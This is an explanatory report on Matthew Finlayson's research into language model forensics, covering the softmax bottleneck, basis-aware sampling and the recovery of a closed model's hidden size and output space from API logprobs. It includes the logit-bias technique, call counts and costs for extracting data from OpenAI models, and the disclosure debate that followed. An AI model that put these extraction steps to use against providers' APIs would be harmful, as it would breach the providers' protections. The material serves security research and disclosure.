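# Matthew Finlayson's research on what language model outputs reveal about hidden models

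## Who is Matthew Finlayson, and how does a language model produce its output?

Matthew Finlayson is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies what outsiders can learn about a language model's internals from its outputs. A language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. The companies behind many of the best-known models sell access to them but keep their internals secret. Finlayson's best-known paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), showed that outsiders can work out a basic dimension of a model from the numbers some companies return alongside the text.

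Finlayson studied computer science and linguistics at Harvard from 2015 to 2021 and did research with Stuart Shieber and Yonatan Belinkov. He then spent two years as a predoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, according to his 2024 CV. In August 2023 he began a PhD at USC under Swabha Swayamdipta and Xiang Ren. A later version of the CV adds a 2024 internship at Meta, a 2025 stay at Berkeley's Simons Institute, and a 2025 fellowship from the US National Science Foundation.

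He was still a PhD candidate in April 2026, when he gave the lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* to a USC class. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, October 2026) lists him at both USC and Goodfire, a company that researches how neural networks work internally. Its acknowledgements still mention the fellowship as supporting his PhD.

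Finlayson calls his field language model forensics. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) defines the term as methods for learning about models and their outputs after the fact, with limited access.

### Closed models and APIs

Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. In his April lecture, Finlayson sorted models into three groups. Fully open models, such as OLMo and Pythia, have public weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training data and training code. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, but its data and training methods stay private. Users of a closed model, such as GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, can only send text in and get text out. On a slide about why companies close their models, he listed money first, then liability, security and safety.

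According to *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, researchers used to routinely report the exact model architecture behind a paper, but developers now often withhold even the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

Programmers reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends the company's servers a request containing the text to continue and some settings, and the servers send back the model's answer. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, describes a setting that also returns a measure of probability for every token in the answer. The user can also request up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities.

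Much of Finlayson's work starts from these extra numbers, which are becoming harder to obtain. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues identified two OpenAI APIs that still supplied what their methods need. By June 2026, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, described access to token probabilities as "increasingly rare". They presume companies withdrew it to block attacks like those Finlayson and others had published.

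### From hidden vector to next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of v tokens. Given some text, a large neural network (now nearly always a transformer) condenses it into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) call d the hidden size in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Whatever the network has computed about the next token has to fit into those d numbers.

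Billions of weights may go into producing h. The steps after it are short, and nearly every model shares them.

The first is a multiplication. The model contains an unembedding matrix W, a table with v rows and d columns, so that each token has a row of its own. To score a token, the model multiplies every entry of h by the matching entry in that token's row and adds up the products. Doing this for all rows gives v raw scores, the logits:

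ℓ = Wh

Logits can be negative, and they have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓᵥ))

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. They depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels.

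APIs usually return the logarithm of each probability, called the logprob. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69, and unlikely tokens have large negative logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues note in the 2024 API paper that software often stores probabilities in this form because it is numerically more stable.

The software can then pick a token in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which often produces repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, but across a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the many tiny probabilities add up, so it occasionally picks an absurd one. Truncation sampling removes the unlikely tokens first and draws from the rest. One version, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Another, nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely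 tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability. In *Closing the Curious Case*, Finlayson and colleagues examined why such a crude rule works so well. Once a token is chosen, the software appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

### A model with three tokens

In two of their papers Finlayson and his co-authors illustrate these steps with a toy model whose hidden size is 1 and whose vocabulary has three tokens. Call the tokens A, B and C, and let

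W = (0.55, 0.71, 0.29).

The hidden vector is now a single number. Suppose the network produces h = 2.55 for some input. The logits are 0.55 × 2.55 = 1.40 for A, 0.71 × 2.55 = 1.81 for B and 0.29 × 2.55 = 0.74 for C. Their exponentials are 4.07, 6.11 and 2.09, which sum to 12.27. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.33 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.17 for C. An API that returned logprobs would report −1.105, −0.697 and −1.768.

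A different input produces a different h, while W stays as it is:

| h | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5.50, −7.10, −2.90 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.92 |
| −2.55 | −1.40, −1.81, −0.74 | 0.28, 0.18, 0.54 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2.55 | 1.40, 1.81, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 |
| 5.10 | 2.81, 3.62, 1.48 | 0.28, 0.64, 0.08 |
| 10 | 5.50, 7.10, 2.90 | 0.17, 0.82, 0.01 |

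Each set of logits is the same triple, W, times some number, so all the sets lie on one straight line through the origin when plotted in three dimensions.

The toy model's three probabilities are positive and sum to one, so they can be plotted as a point inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one token. As h increases from very negative to very positive, this point moves along a single curve from near corner C, through the centre of the triangle, towards corner B. The model can never produce a point off that curve.

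Token A can never be the single most likely token, because its entry in W, 0.55, lies between the other two. Token B is more likely than A when h is positive, and token C is more likely than A when h is negative. The probability of A never rises above about 0.34. If the correct probability of A after some sentence were 0.8, this model could not produce it. A better network before the last layer would not help, because the network only chooses a position on the curve.

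Everywhere on the curve, the logprob of B minus the logprob of A is 0.16h, and the logprob of A minus the logprob of C is 0.26h. So the first gap is 8/13 of the second, whatever the input. At h = 2.55, for example, the gaps are 0.408 and 0.663. An outsider who has never seen W can calculate this ratio from any single output except the one at h = 0, and then use it to work out the third probability in every later output from the other two.

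Curves are awkward to reason about for real models. Finlayson shows a way around this in the blog post *The Softmax Function is Linear*, whose title claim most respondents to his Twitter poll did not believe. Softmax uses exponentials and is not linear under ordinary arithmetic, but it is linear under suitable definitions of addition and scaling for probability distributions. Adding two distributions means multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to one. Scaling a distribution by a number means raising each entry to that power and rescaling.

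We can check this against the table. Doubling h from 2.55 to 5.10 doubles the logits, so under the new rules it should also double the distribution, which means squaring each entry and rescaling. Squaring 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17 gives about 0.11, 0.25 and 0.03, which rescale to 0.28, 0.64 and 0.08, the values in the table. Under these rules, the toy model's curve is also a straight line.

The practical counterpart is the centred log ratio, which Finlayson and colleagues use in the 2024 API paper. It subtracts the average of an output's logprobs from each logprob. For h = 2.55, the average is −1.190, and subtracting it leaves 0.085, 0.493 and −0.578. Subtracting the average of the three logits from each logit gives the same numbers. Anyone who has all the logprobs can therefore recover the logits, apart from an added constant that softmax ignores.

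### The softmax bottleneck

The straight line in the toy model is the simplest case of a general rule. With a hidden vector of d numbers, the product Wh is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, and the entries of h are the weights:

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Two columns can reach only the points of a plane, three columns those of a three-dimensional space, and d columns those of a d-dimensional space, or one with fewer dimensions if some columns are combinations of others. The logits are points in a v-dimensional space, but they stay within this smaller one whatever the input. Because softmax is linear in Finlayson's sense, the probabilities stay within d dimensions as well. Finlayson and colleagues call the space of possible outputs the model's image.

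In real models, d is much smaller than v. Finlayson and colleagues report in the token-rankings paper that the unembedding matrix of Olmo 3, a recent model from the Allen Institute, is 100,352 by 4,096. The model's outputs can therefore vary in about 4% of the vocabulary's dimensions.

Yang, Dai and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). They imagined a table with one row for every possible context, one column for every token, and the token's true logprob in each cell. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. They proved that if d is smaller than the rank minus one, the model's probabilities are wrong for at least one context, however powerful the network that computes h.

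Whether this hurts in practice depends on the rank of the true table, which nobody can measure. Yang and colleagues suspected that it is very high. They pointed out that "korea" is likely to follow "north" in a news article on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on American domestic history, and that language is full of such dependencies. A low rank would also mean that a few hundred basic patterns could generate every meaning, and they knew of no concept in linguistics that corresponds to such patterns.

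They tested the argument with an alternative last layer that computes several softmax distributions and averages them, so the output is no longer confined to the d-dimensional space. On Penn Treebank, then a standard test, it lowered the best perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) from 51.1 to 47.69. This result supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a new layer can help for other reasons. The obvious fix, raising d to match v, would require far more parameters. With Olmo 3's vocabulary, W alone would need ten billion entries.

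Hidden sizes were typically in the hundreds when Yang and colleagues wrote, and they are now in the thousands. Most models still end in a single softmax, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Basri and Jacobs (2026) argue for the claim in their title, *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, and those tokens matter most for generating text. The toy model exaggerates the problem here, because its single dimension means token A can never be the most likely, while almost any token can be in a model with thousands of dimensions. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the bottleneck harms training. The signal that corrects a model's weights has to pass backwards through the same narrow layer, and by their measurements 95 to 99% of its magnitude is lost there.

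Finlayson's work on hidden models relies only on the geometric fact, which holds for any model whose last layer multiplies a short vector by a tall matrix. The work therefore does not depend on who is right about whether this geometry harms the text.

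## What did he find about how models work and why their text degenerates?

In *Closing the Curious Case*, written in 2023 and published in 2024, Finlayson and colleagues argue that a model's narrow last layer harms its text. They say this softmax bottleneck causes errors in the model's probabilities, and that a sampler can use the unembedding matrix to avoid some of them. His earlier work was on open models and dealt with grammar, instructions and mathematics.

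### Early studies

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Finlayson and Aaron Mueller (joint first authors), Shieber and colleagues, looked for the parts of a network that get the verb right in phrases like "The key to the cabinets is", where the nearest noun is plural. The team took six sentence structures with 300 prompts each, switched the subject between singular and plural, and measured how much the odds of the two verb forms changed in GPT-2 and two other models. When subject and verb were adjacent, this "total effect" was between 1,000 and 5,000. A value of 1,000 corresponds to a preference of about 32 to 1 for the right form both before and after the switch. Larger models did not score higher. The team then kept the prompt fixed and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had after the switch. With subject and verb adjacent,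 the neurons' influence grew towards GPT-2's last layers. With even one word in between, it peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. The team took this as evidence of two separate mechanisms. Sentences with similar syntax also relied on similar neurons. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, showed no consistent pattern, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the sharing of mechanisms at the level of attention heads as largely unexplored.

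In *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (2022), Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues at the Allen Institute replaced English instructions with regular expressions, short formulas that define a set of strings. Given a formula and a string of a's and b's, the model had to answer whether the string matched. The team trained ByT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 formulas with 20 strings each and tested it on 500 new ones. Its average accuracy was 97.1%, but it reached 90% accuracy on only 89.6% of the formulas. It did worst on formulas that match many strings, formulas that require counting in cycles (such as checking for an even number of a's), and strings that require keeping track of many intermediate states. On a harder set built from these features, it reached 90% accuracy on 65.6% of formulas. When the team trained it on one set and tested it on the other, that share fell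 to between 11.0% and 23.4%. Today's models follow long instructions in plain English and write working programs from them, so these scores are out of date, but the difficulties the team identified may still be relevant.

The mathematics benchmark *Līla* (Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues, 2022) combines 20 existing datasets into 23 tasks with 133,815 questions, from simple arithmetic to calculus and linear algebra, and includes Python programs that compute the answers. Finlayson was joint first author with Swaroop Mishra and one of two corresponding authors. The best model scored 60.40%. A smaller model that the team trained on all the tasks together scored 0.480 (out of 1) when it wrote a Python program that was then run, and 0.252 when it answered directly. Since then, models have gone from failing at school word problems to proving theorems that mathematicians had left open.

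### Why sampling needs truncation

Drawing tokens in proportion to a model's probabilities occasionally produces an absurd token, which spoils the text because it becomes part of the context for everything after it. If such tokens together get 1% of the probability at every step, a passage of 200 tokens has only a 13% chance of containing none. With the right probabilities, this way of sampling would give text much like the text the model was trained on. The title of Finlayson's paper refers to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the 2020 paper in which Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling as a remedy.

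Truncation works well, but it was unclear why. The usual intuition was that models give a little probability to many tokens that should have almost none. Finlayson and colleagues looked for a condition under which a threshold is guaranteed to remove such tokens.

The model gives token i a probability p̂ᵢ, and the token's true probability is qᵢ. The authors admit that it is not entirely clear what "true" means for natural language, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. If the model never underestimates a logprob by more than δ, every token gets at least exp(−δ) times its true probability.

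Take exp(δ) = 1.9 and a token that can never come next. The true probabilities of all the other tokens sum to 1, and the model gives each of them at least 1/1.9 of its true value, so together they get at least 0.53. That leaves at most 0.47 for the impossible token. The same argument for any token and any δ gives Theorem 1:

p̂ᵢ − qᵢ ≤ (1 − exp(−δ)) × (1 − qᵢ) ≤ 1 − exp(−δ)

So if the model underestimates logprobs by at most δ, it overestimates any probability by at most 1 − exp(−δ). A sampler that keeps only tokens to which the model gives a probability above that bound will never pick one whose true probability is zero. An impossible token has a true logprob of minus infinity, so a logprob can be overestimated without limit, which is why the argument starts from underestimation.

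The proof is sound, but its assumption is very demanding at the thresholds people use. In the paper's search over settings for GPT-2, the best values for the two samplers with an explicit threshold were between 0.0003 and 0.002. Theorem 1 provides a guarantee at 0.002 only if the model gives every token at least 99.8% of its true probability, and no language model is that accurate. If GPT-2 gives even one token half the probability it should have, the threshold needed for the guarantee rises to 0.5, which leaves at most one token to choose from.

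Finlayson and his coauthors also derive a limit on δ without any assumption about accuracy. A true logprob cannot exceed 0, so the error cannot exceed the size of the model's lowest logprob. This limit is far too loose to use. Even if a model spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the threshold would be 0.99998.

Theorem 1 covers the worst case, in which the model underestimates the probability of every other token by the full factor and assigns all the missing probability to a single impossible token. Real errors are presumably more spread out, which may be why much lower thresholds work well. The theorem explains why this kind of rule can work, but not why a threshold of 0.002 does.

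### Basis-aware sampling

Thresholds also fail when the model ranks a bad token above a good one, because no threshold can remove the first and keep the second. After the word "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives a probability of 0.43 to "Swift", 0.0022 to the fragment "Sw" and 0.0017 to "Hanson". Finlayson and colleagues suspect that "Sw" ranks above "Hanson" because its row in the unembedding matrix W points in a similar direction to the row for "Swift", so a hidden vector that raises one also raises the other.

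Their second method uses W to look for such cases. It starts from training, which adjusts a model to minimise cross-entropy: the average of −log p̂ over tokens drawn from the true distribution. Suppose that for some context the network has found the best possible hidden vector h. No small change to h can then reduce the cross-entropy, so its slope in each of the d directions is zero. That slope works out as Wᵀp̂ − Wᵀq, which gives

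Wᵀq = Wᵀp̂

Here Wᵀp̂ is the average of the rows of W, weighted by the model's probabilities. At the minimum, then, this average matches the one under the true distribution, though many of the model's individual probabilities may be wrong. The true distribution must be one of those that share this average. So if all of them give token i nonzero probability, the true one does too, which is Theorem 2.

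The full method, basis-aware threshold (BAT) sampling, combines this with the earlier assumption about δ. The sampler draws a token i from the model's distribution and rejects it if there is any distribution p such that

- pᵢ = 0,
- no entry pⱼ is greater than p̂ⱼ × exp(δ), and
- Wᵀp = Wᵀp̂.

If no such p exists, the sampler keeps the token. Without the last condition, the test is the same as a plain threshold at 1 − exp(−δ), because the other tokens can hold all the probability exactly when token i's probability is at or below that level.

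The toy model from the previous section shows the difference. At h = 2.55, its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and the entries of W average about 0.585. With exp(δ) = 1.9, the true probabilities can be at most 0.63, 0.95 and 0.32.

| Token | Distribution that excludes it and keeps the average | Within the limits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.70, 0.30) | Yes | Reject |
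| B | None: A and C alone average at most 0.55 | – | Keep |
| C | (0.78, 0.22, 0) | No: A exceeds 0.63 | Keep |

The sampler rejects A and keeps C, although the model gives A about twice the probability. A plain threshold of 0.47 would keep only B. Without the δ limit, the condition on W would also keep only B, since (0.78, 0.22, 0) has the right average. Only the two conditions together rule out every distribution in which C has zero probability.

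After "Taylor", one version of the method rejects "Sw" and keeps "Hanson", but it also rejects "Lee" and "Martin", which are plausible surnames. After a prompt ending "The capital of Ghana is", it keeps "Acc", the start of "Accra", but also "Ab" and "Kum", which the threshold methods discard. It keeps these last two because it tests whether a token could ever come next in real text, which sometimes contains wrong answers.

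The sampler needs W, or at least a basis for the model's image, so it could run on a closed model only if the API revealed one.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-2, which continued 5,000 openings of 35 tokens each from a collection of web text. They scored the results with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated texts resemble human writing (higher is better). The main comparison was with eta sampling, whose threshold depends on how spread out the model's distribution is. Stricter samplers produce safer and less varied text, so a careless comparison could favor a method just because its setting was stricter. To prevent this, they set each pair of methods to reject the same share of tokens in human-written text.

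At the settings that gave the best MAUVE scores for the ordinary methods, no method won consistently across model sizes. BAT with eta thresholds did especially well on GPT-2 Large, while a version based on nucleus sampling did so badly in early trials that the authors dropped it. The clearest gains came at stricter settings, closer to always taking the top token:

| GPT-2 size | Eta sampling | BAT with eta |
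|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 |

Human judges saw much less difference. They preferred BAT to eta sampling by 0.43 to 0.38 at a looser setting, with the rest ties, but split almost evenly at a stricter one, 0.48 to 0.47. They also preferred strict BAT to loose BAT, by 0.50 to 0.42. But each judge saw only one continuation per method, so they could not reward variety.

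The time needed to check tokens is a serious obstacle. Each check means solving a linear program (a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints) with one variable for each of the 50,257 tokens and about twice as many constraints. Only one commercial solver could do this in around a minute. Finlayson and his coauthors therefore replaced the hundreds of equations from W with about 20 that capture its most important directions, which cut the time to about a second. This shortcut can make the sampler reject more tokens, but never fewer. Tokens above the plain threshold need no check, so the average time was about 0.1 seconds per token. For some openings, a version with a fixed threshold rejected every token.

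When Finlayson and his coauthors restored more of the equations, again matching the share of human text rejected, MAUVE rose. They call this direct evidence that controlling for the bottleneck reduces errors. The result does show that W contains useful information about which tokens to distrust. But errors with another cause could also spread to tokens with similar rows in W, and the same equations might catch them.

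### Does the bottleneck cause the errors?

Theorem 2 assumes that the model has minimised cross-entropy for the given context. Real training minimises average cross-entropy over billions of contexts, which all share the same weights, so the h for any one context may not be the best for it.

Recent measurements suggest that models' predictions often differ substantially from the text they were trained on. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of Pythia models with how often each token followed the same text in their training data. For a fifth of the sampled contexts, the match was almost perfect. Many of the worst mismatches were in contexts that occurred only once or twice, too few times for the counts to be reliable. But even among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the mismatch was larger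 where many continuations were possible (a correlation of 0.81 for the largest model), which is where the choice of sampling method matters.

Izzo then asked how much of the gap the bottleneck could explain. He fitted a table of logits directly to the observed frequencies for about 84,000 contexts, restricting it only to at most 2,560 dimensions, the hidden size of one mid-sized Pythia model. The fit was far closer than that of any trained model, including the largest, so a narrow last layer allowed much better predictions than the models made. Izzo cautions that training involves about 300 billion predictions, and a fit that works for 84,000 contexts may not extend to all of them. He also let the output matrix vary in the fit, so the result does not test whether Wᵀq = Wᵀp̂ holds for a model's actual matrix. His counts could be used to test that on the most frequent contexts.

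*Lost in Backpropagation* contains a clearer example of training that misses an available minimum. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. Two hidden dimensions are enough to represent it, and their model had 576. The model learned the language with a vocabulary of 1,024, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried. Their explanation is that the correction reaching the hidden vector during training is Wᵀ(p̂ − q), the same expression as in Theorem 2, so an error that leaves the average row unchanged produces no correction in the rest of the network. On this view, the bottleneck damages a model's probabilities mostly by making them harder to learn.

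Basri and Jacobs derive bounds on how many of the most likely tokens a model with a narrow last layer can get right, and show that the number is rather large even if W is random. The forum post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* explains the core of the proof. For any chosen set of tokens, one can solve for a hidden vector that gives all of them the same logit, and with high probability every other token gets a lower one. Making the vector longer widens the gap, until the chosen tokens share nearly all the probability. The post notes that the proof relies on some simplifying assumptions and that a trained network is unlikely to find its vectors this way, since the calculation inverts a different matrix for each input.

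Much of this is compatible with Finlayson's account. If a model can get the probabilities of the most likely tokens right but has to compromise on the rest, discarding the rest is a sensible remedy. *Closing the Curious Case* suggests that this is why the field has been able to ignore the bottleneck. It reports that after truncation, GPT-2 XL's outputs are no longer confined to 1,600 dimensions. That is weak support, because setting entries to zero by almost any rule would have the same effect.

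The conflict is over what BAT adds to a plain threshold. Its advantage depends on the bottleneck pushing bad tokens above good ones among fairly likely candidates, such as "Sw", which ranks about thirtieth after "Taylor". Basri and Jacobs's bounds imply that a narrow layer need not cause errors among such likely tokens. It still might in a trained model, because the bounds concern what is possible and GPT-2 may have learned something worse. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites both papers to support the claim that the bottleneck partly limits models in practice, which is a generous reading of Basri and Jacobs. On the present evidence, the bottleneck is a plausible source of the errors that truncation removes, but Izzo's results suggest that it is not the main one.

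## How can API answers reveal the size of a hidden model?

The outputs of a model with hidden size d can vary in only d directions, because of the softmax bottleneck. In their 2024 API paper, Finlayson and colleagues used this limit to measure hidden size. Collecting enough outputs and counting the directions in which they vary gives d.

### Counting independent outputs

The method starts from full outputs, which give a logprob for every token in the vocabulary, and centres each output by subtracting its average logprob from every entry. It then counts how many centred outputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them can be made by scaling and adding the others. At first, almost every new output raises the count. Once the count reaches d, the model's hidden size, it stops rising because every further output is a combination of those already collected.

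In the toy model, W = (0.55, 0.71, 0.29), and subtracting its average gives (0.033, 0.193, −0.227). Every centred output is h times this triple. For example, the output is (0.085, 0.493, −0.578) at h = 2.55 and (−0.333, −1.933, 2.267) at h = −10. The number of linearly independent outputs is therefore one, which is the model's hidden size.

An exact count of independent outputs would keep rising with real data, because rounding pushes each output slightly off the d-dimensional space and makes it look independent of the others. Finlayson and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which the collected outputs extend furthest, then the furthest direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction gets a singular value that measures how far the outputs extend along it. Only d directions contain real variation. The remaining singular values would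 be zero without rounding and are close to zero in practice, so a plot of the values in order drops sharply at index d.

The team checked this on open Pythia models with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024, using a different one-token prompt for each output. For every model, the drop came exactly at the hidden size, d.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, developed nearly the same method at the same time. Their method measured hidden size to within one dimension on five of six open models, the largest of which has a hidden size of 8,192. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 dimensions instead of 768, because about a dozen vary so little that they appear only at higher numerical precision. The method can therefore undercount, since it detects only the dimensions a model noticeably uses.

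### Full outputs from five logprobs

In early 2024 OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs, but a setting called logit bias let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* shows how to use such a setting to find the logprobs of all the other tokens. The user adds a large bias to a few unlikely tokens to push them into the top five, then reads their logprobs and corrects for the bias.

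The correction needs one unbiased token for comparison. Suppose an API for the toy model returns only the top two tokens, and h = 2.55. Without a bias, it returns B at −0.697 and A at −1.105. If the user adds 2 to the logit of C, the API returns C at −0.505 and B at −1.434. B's logit is unchanged, so its logprob fell by 0.737 only because the softmax now divides by a larger total, which lowers C's logprob by the same amount. Adding 0.737 to −0.505 and subtracting the bias of 2 gives C's true logprob, −1.768.

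When a call returns five logprobs, one is for the comparison token and four are for new tokens. OpenAI's API also returned slightly different logprobs for identical requests, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues therefore kept a second unbiased token in the top five, which left room for three new tokens per call. The difference between the two unbiased logprobs does not change with the bias, so it identifies which version of the output a call has returned.

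Collecting d independent full outputs, where d is the hidden size, gives the model's image, and later outputs then take far fewer API calls to recover. Each one is a combination of the outputs already collected, so about d of its logprobs are enough to solve for the weights of that combination and calculate the rest. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, this reduces the number of calls per output from about 20,000 to about 800.

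Slightly more than d tokens will normally show the same d directions as the whole vocabulary, so measuring the hidden size doesn't require full outputs. If the API returns k logprobs per call, the number of calls grows with d²/k for the size and with vd/k for the image. For a model of these dimensions, the image takes about 24 times as many calls.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated what the image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost:

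| What the API returns | Calls per full output | Price of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen token | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Five logprobs, fastest method | 20,000 | $410 |
| Five logprobs, numerically stable method | 25,000 | $512 |
| Five logprobs that vary between calls | 133,000 | $2,724 |

At the same price per call, finding the size alone would cost about $17 with the fastest method and about $110 with the method for varying answers. The cost in the first row looks too low because it assumes eight calls per token. Narrowing a range of 100 to a width of one millionth by repeated halving takes 27 calls, which would raise the cost to about $55,000.

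### The gpt-3.5-turbo estimate

Between 1 and 19 February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The singular values of these outputs dropped between index 4,600 and 4,650. The team concluded that the hidden size was no larger than this, reasoning that faulty outputs can only add directions. But the GPT-2 Small result shows that the count can also be too low, so the hidden size could be larger.

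The hidden size given in the paper's abstract, 4,096, is an inference based on two shaky assumptions. The first is that hidden sizes are usually powers of two, but according to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, which is not. The second is that errors in the team's code or OpenAI's corrupted about 500 outputs, each of which added a false direction. This would require about one output in twelve to be faulty.

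The LessWrong explainer *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* proposes 4,608, at about even odds. Both 4,608 (9 × 512) and the number of processing units in Nvidia's A100 chip (108) are multiples of nine, so a matrix of that width divides conveniently among the units. 4,608 is the better guess because it lies within the measured range and doesn't require assuming that some outputs were faulty. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) later used the raw measurement, assuming around 4,600 for the same model in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*.

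The 2024 API paper also suggests that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 do. This inference is weaker still, since hidden size does not determine the number of layers. The estimate also covers only active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so the total could be much higher. According to the explainer, 7 billion active parameters is also roughly consistent with a hidden size of 4,608, and the total is likely three or four times that number.

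Outsiders can probably no longer repeat the measurement. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives 23 October 2026 as the announced shutdown date for this version.

### The sizes that OpenAI confirmed

Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, had OpenAI's permission to test five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes they found were exactly right.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of the size | Cost of the last layer |
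|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the whole unembedding matrix W, up to multiplication by an unknown d-by-d matrix, for under $20 in total. In the toy model, doubling W and halving every h would leave all the outputs unchanged, so an outsider could not tell the two versions apart. Larger models allow many more changes of this kind, and the team proved that an outsider cannot determine W exactly.

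These confirmations show that the method works on OpenAI's API, but they cover other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, so they don't settle whether 4,096 is correct. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo sizes, and they agreed. They published the three smaller sizes because OpenAI had deprecated those models, and they reasoned that disclosure could therefore do no harm. OpenAI's announced shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 was 28 September 2026, so the same reasoning now seems to apply to that model's size.

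### A bug or a feature?

The two teams found the same leak but drew opposite conclusions. Carlini and colleagues call it a vulnerability. They told every company they knew was affected, deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models, and published after defences were in place. They argue that the weakness exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that others were likely to find it, as Finlayson's team did.

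Finlayson and colleagues prefer to see the ability to measure a hidden model's size as a feature, because it lets customers notice when a company swaps in a smaller model without telling them. They expect such checks to build trust, and they conclude that companies do not need to change their APIs.

The evidence favours Finlayson's side on how much harm comes from revealing the size itself. Carlini and colleagues concede that knowing the last layer has no immediate practical consequences, and they see no obvious way to reach the layers before it. They worry mainly about what could happen later, such as the stolen layer being used in ways that might strengthen other attacks. Knowing the width, d, does not help a competitor build a better model, though the company does lose a secret, and width is a clue to a model's total size and so to its running costs.

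Finlayson and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that cheap access to full outputs is unlikely to do harm. Their reason is that copying a model from its outputs and reconstructing hidden prompts were already known threats, which their method only makes more efficient. But high cost can be a company's main protection against a known attack, and knowing the image cuts the cost per output by a factor of about 25.

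The promised accountability also depends on the company leaving the necessary settings in place and returning numbers it hasn't manipulated. Carlini and colleagues show how a company could cheat by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide with little effect on its predictions. A customer might catch a careless model change, but would have trouble detecting one the company was determined to hide.

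### Defences and their costs

Hiding logprobs is a weak defence if users can still set logit bias. A user can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The most efficient version that Carlini and colleagues tested took 3.7 calls per token, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues add that once someone has published a model's image, others need this search for only d tokens per output.

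Removing logit bias would stop both teams' methods, but developers use it to block unwanted words and keep output in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses. They also consider milder measures, such as adding noise to the outputs, limiting biased queries per prompt, and detecting suspicious queries. Noise makes the outputs less useful to everyone. A limit would require the company to track all its customers' queries together, because one person can open many accounts. Attackers have often evaded such detection systems. A model without a softmax bottleneck would end the leak, but the company would have to train a new one.

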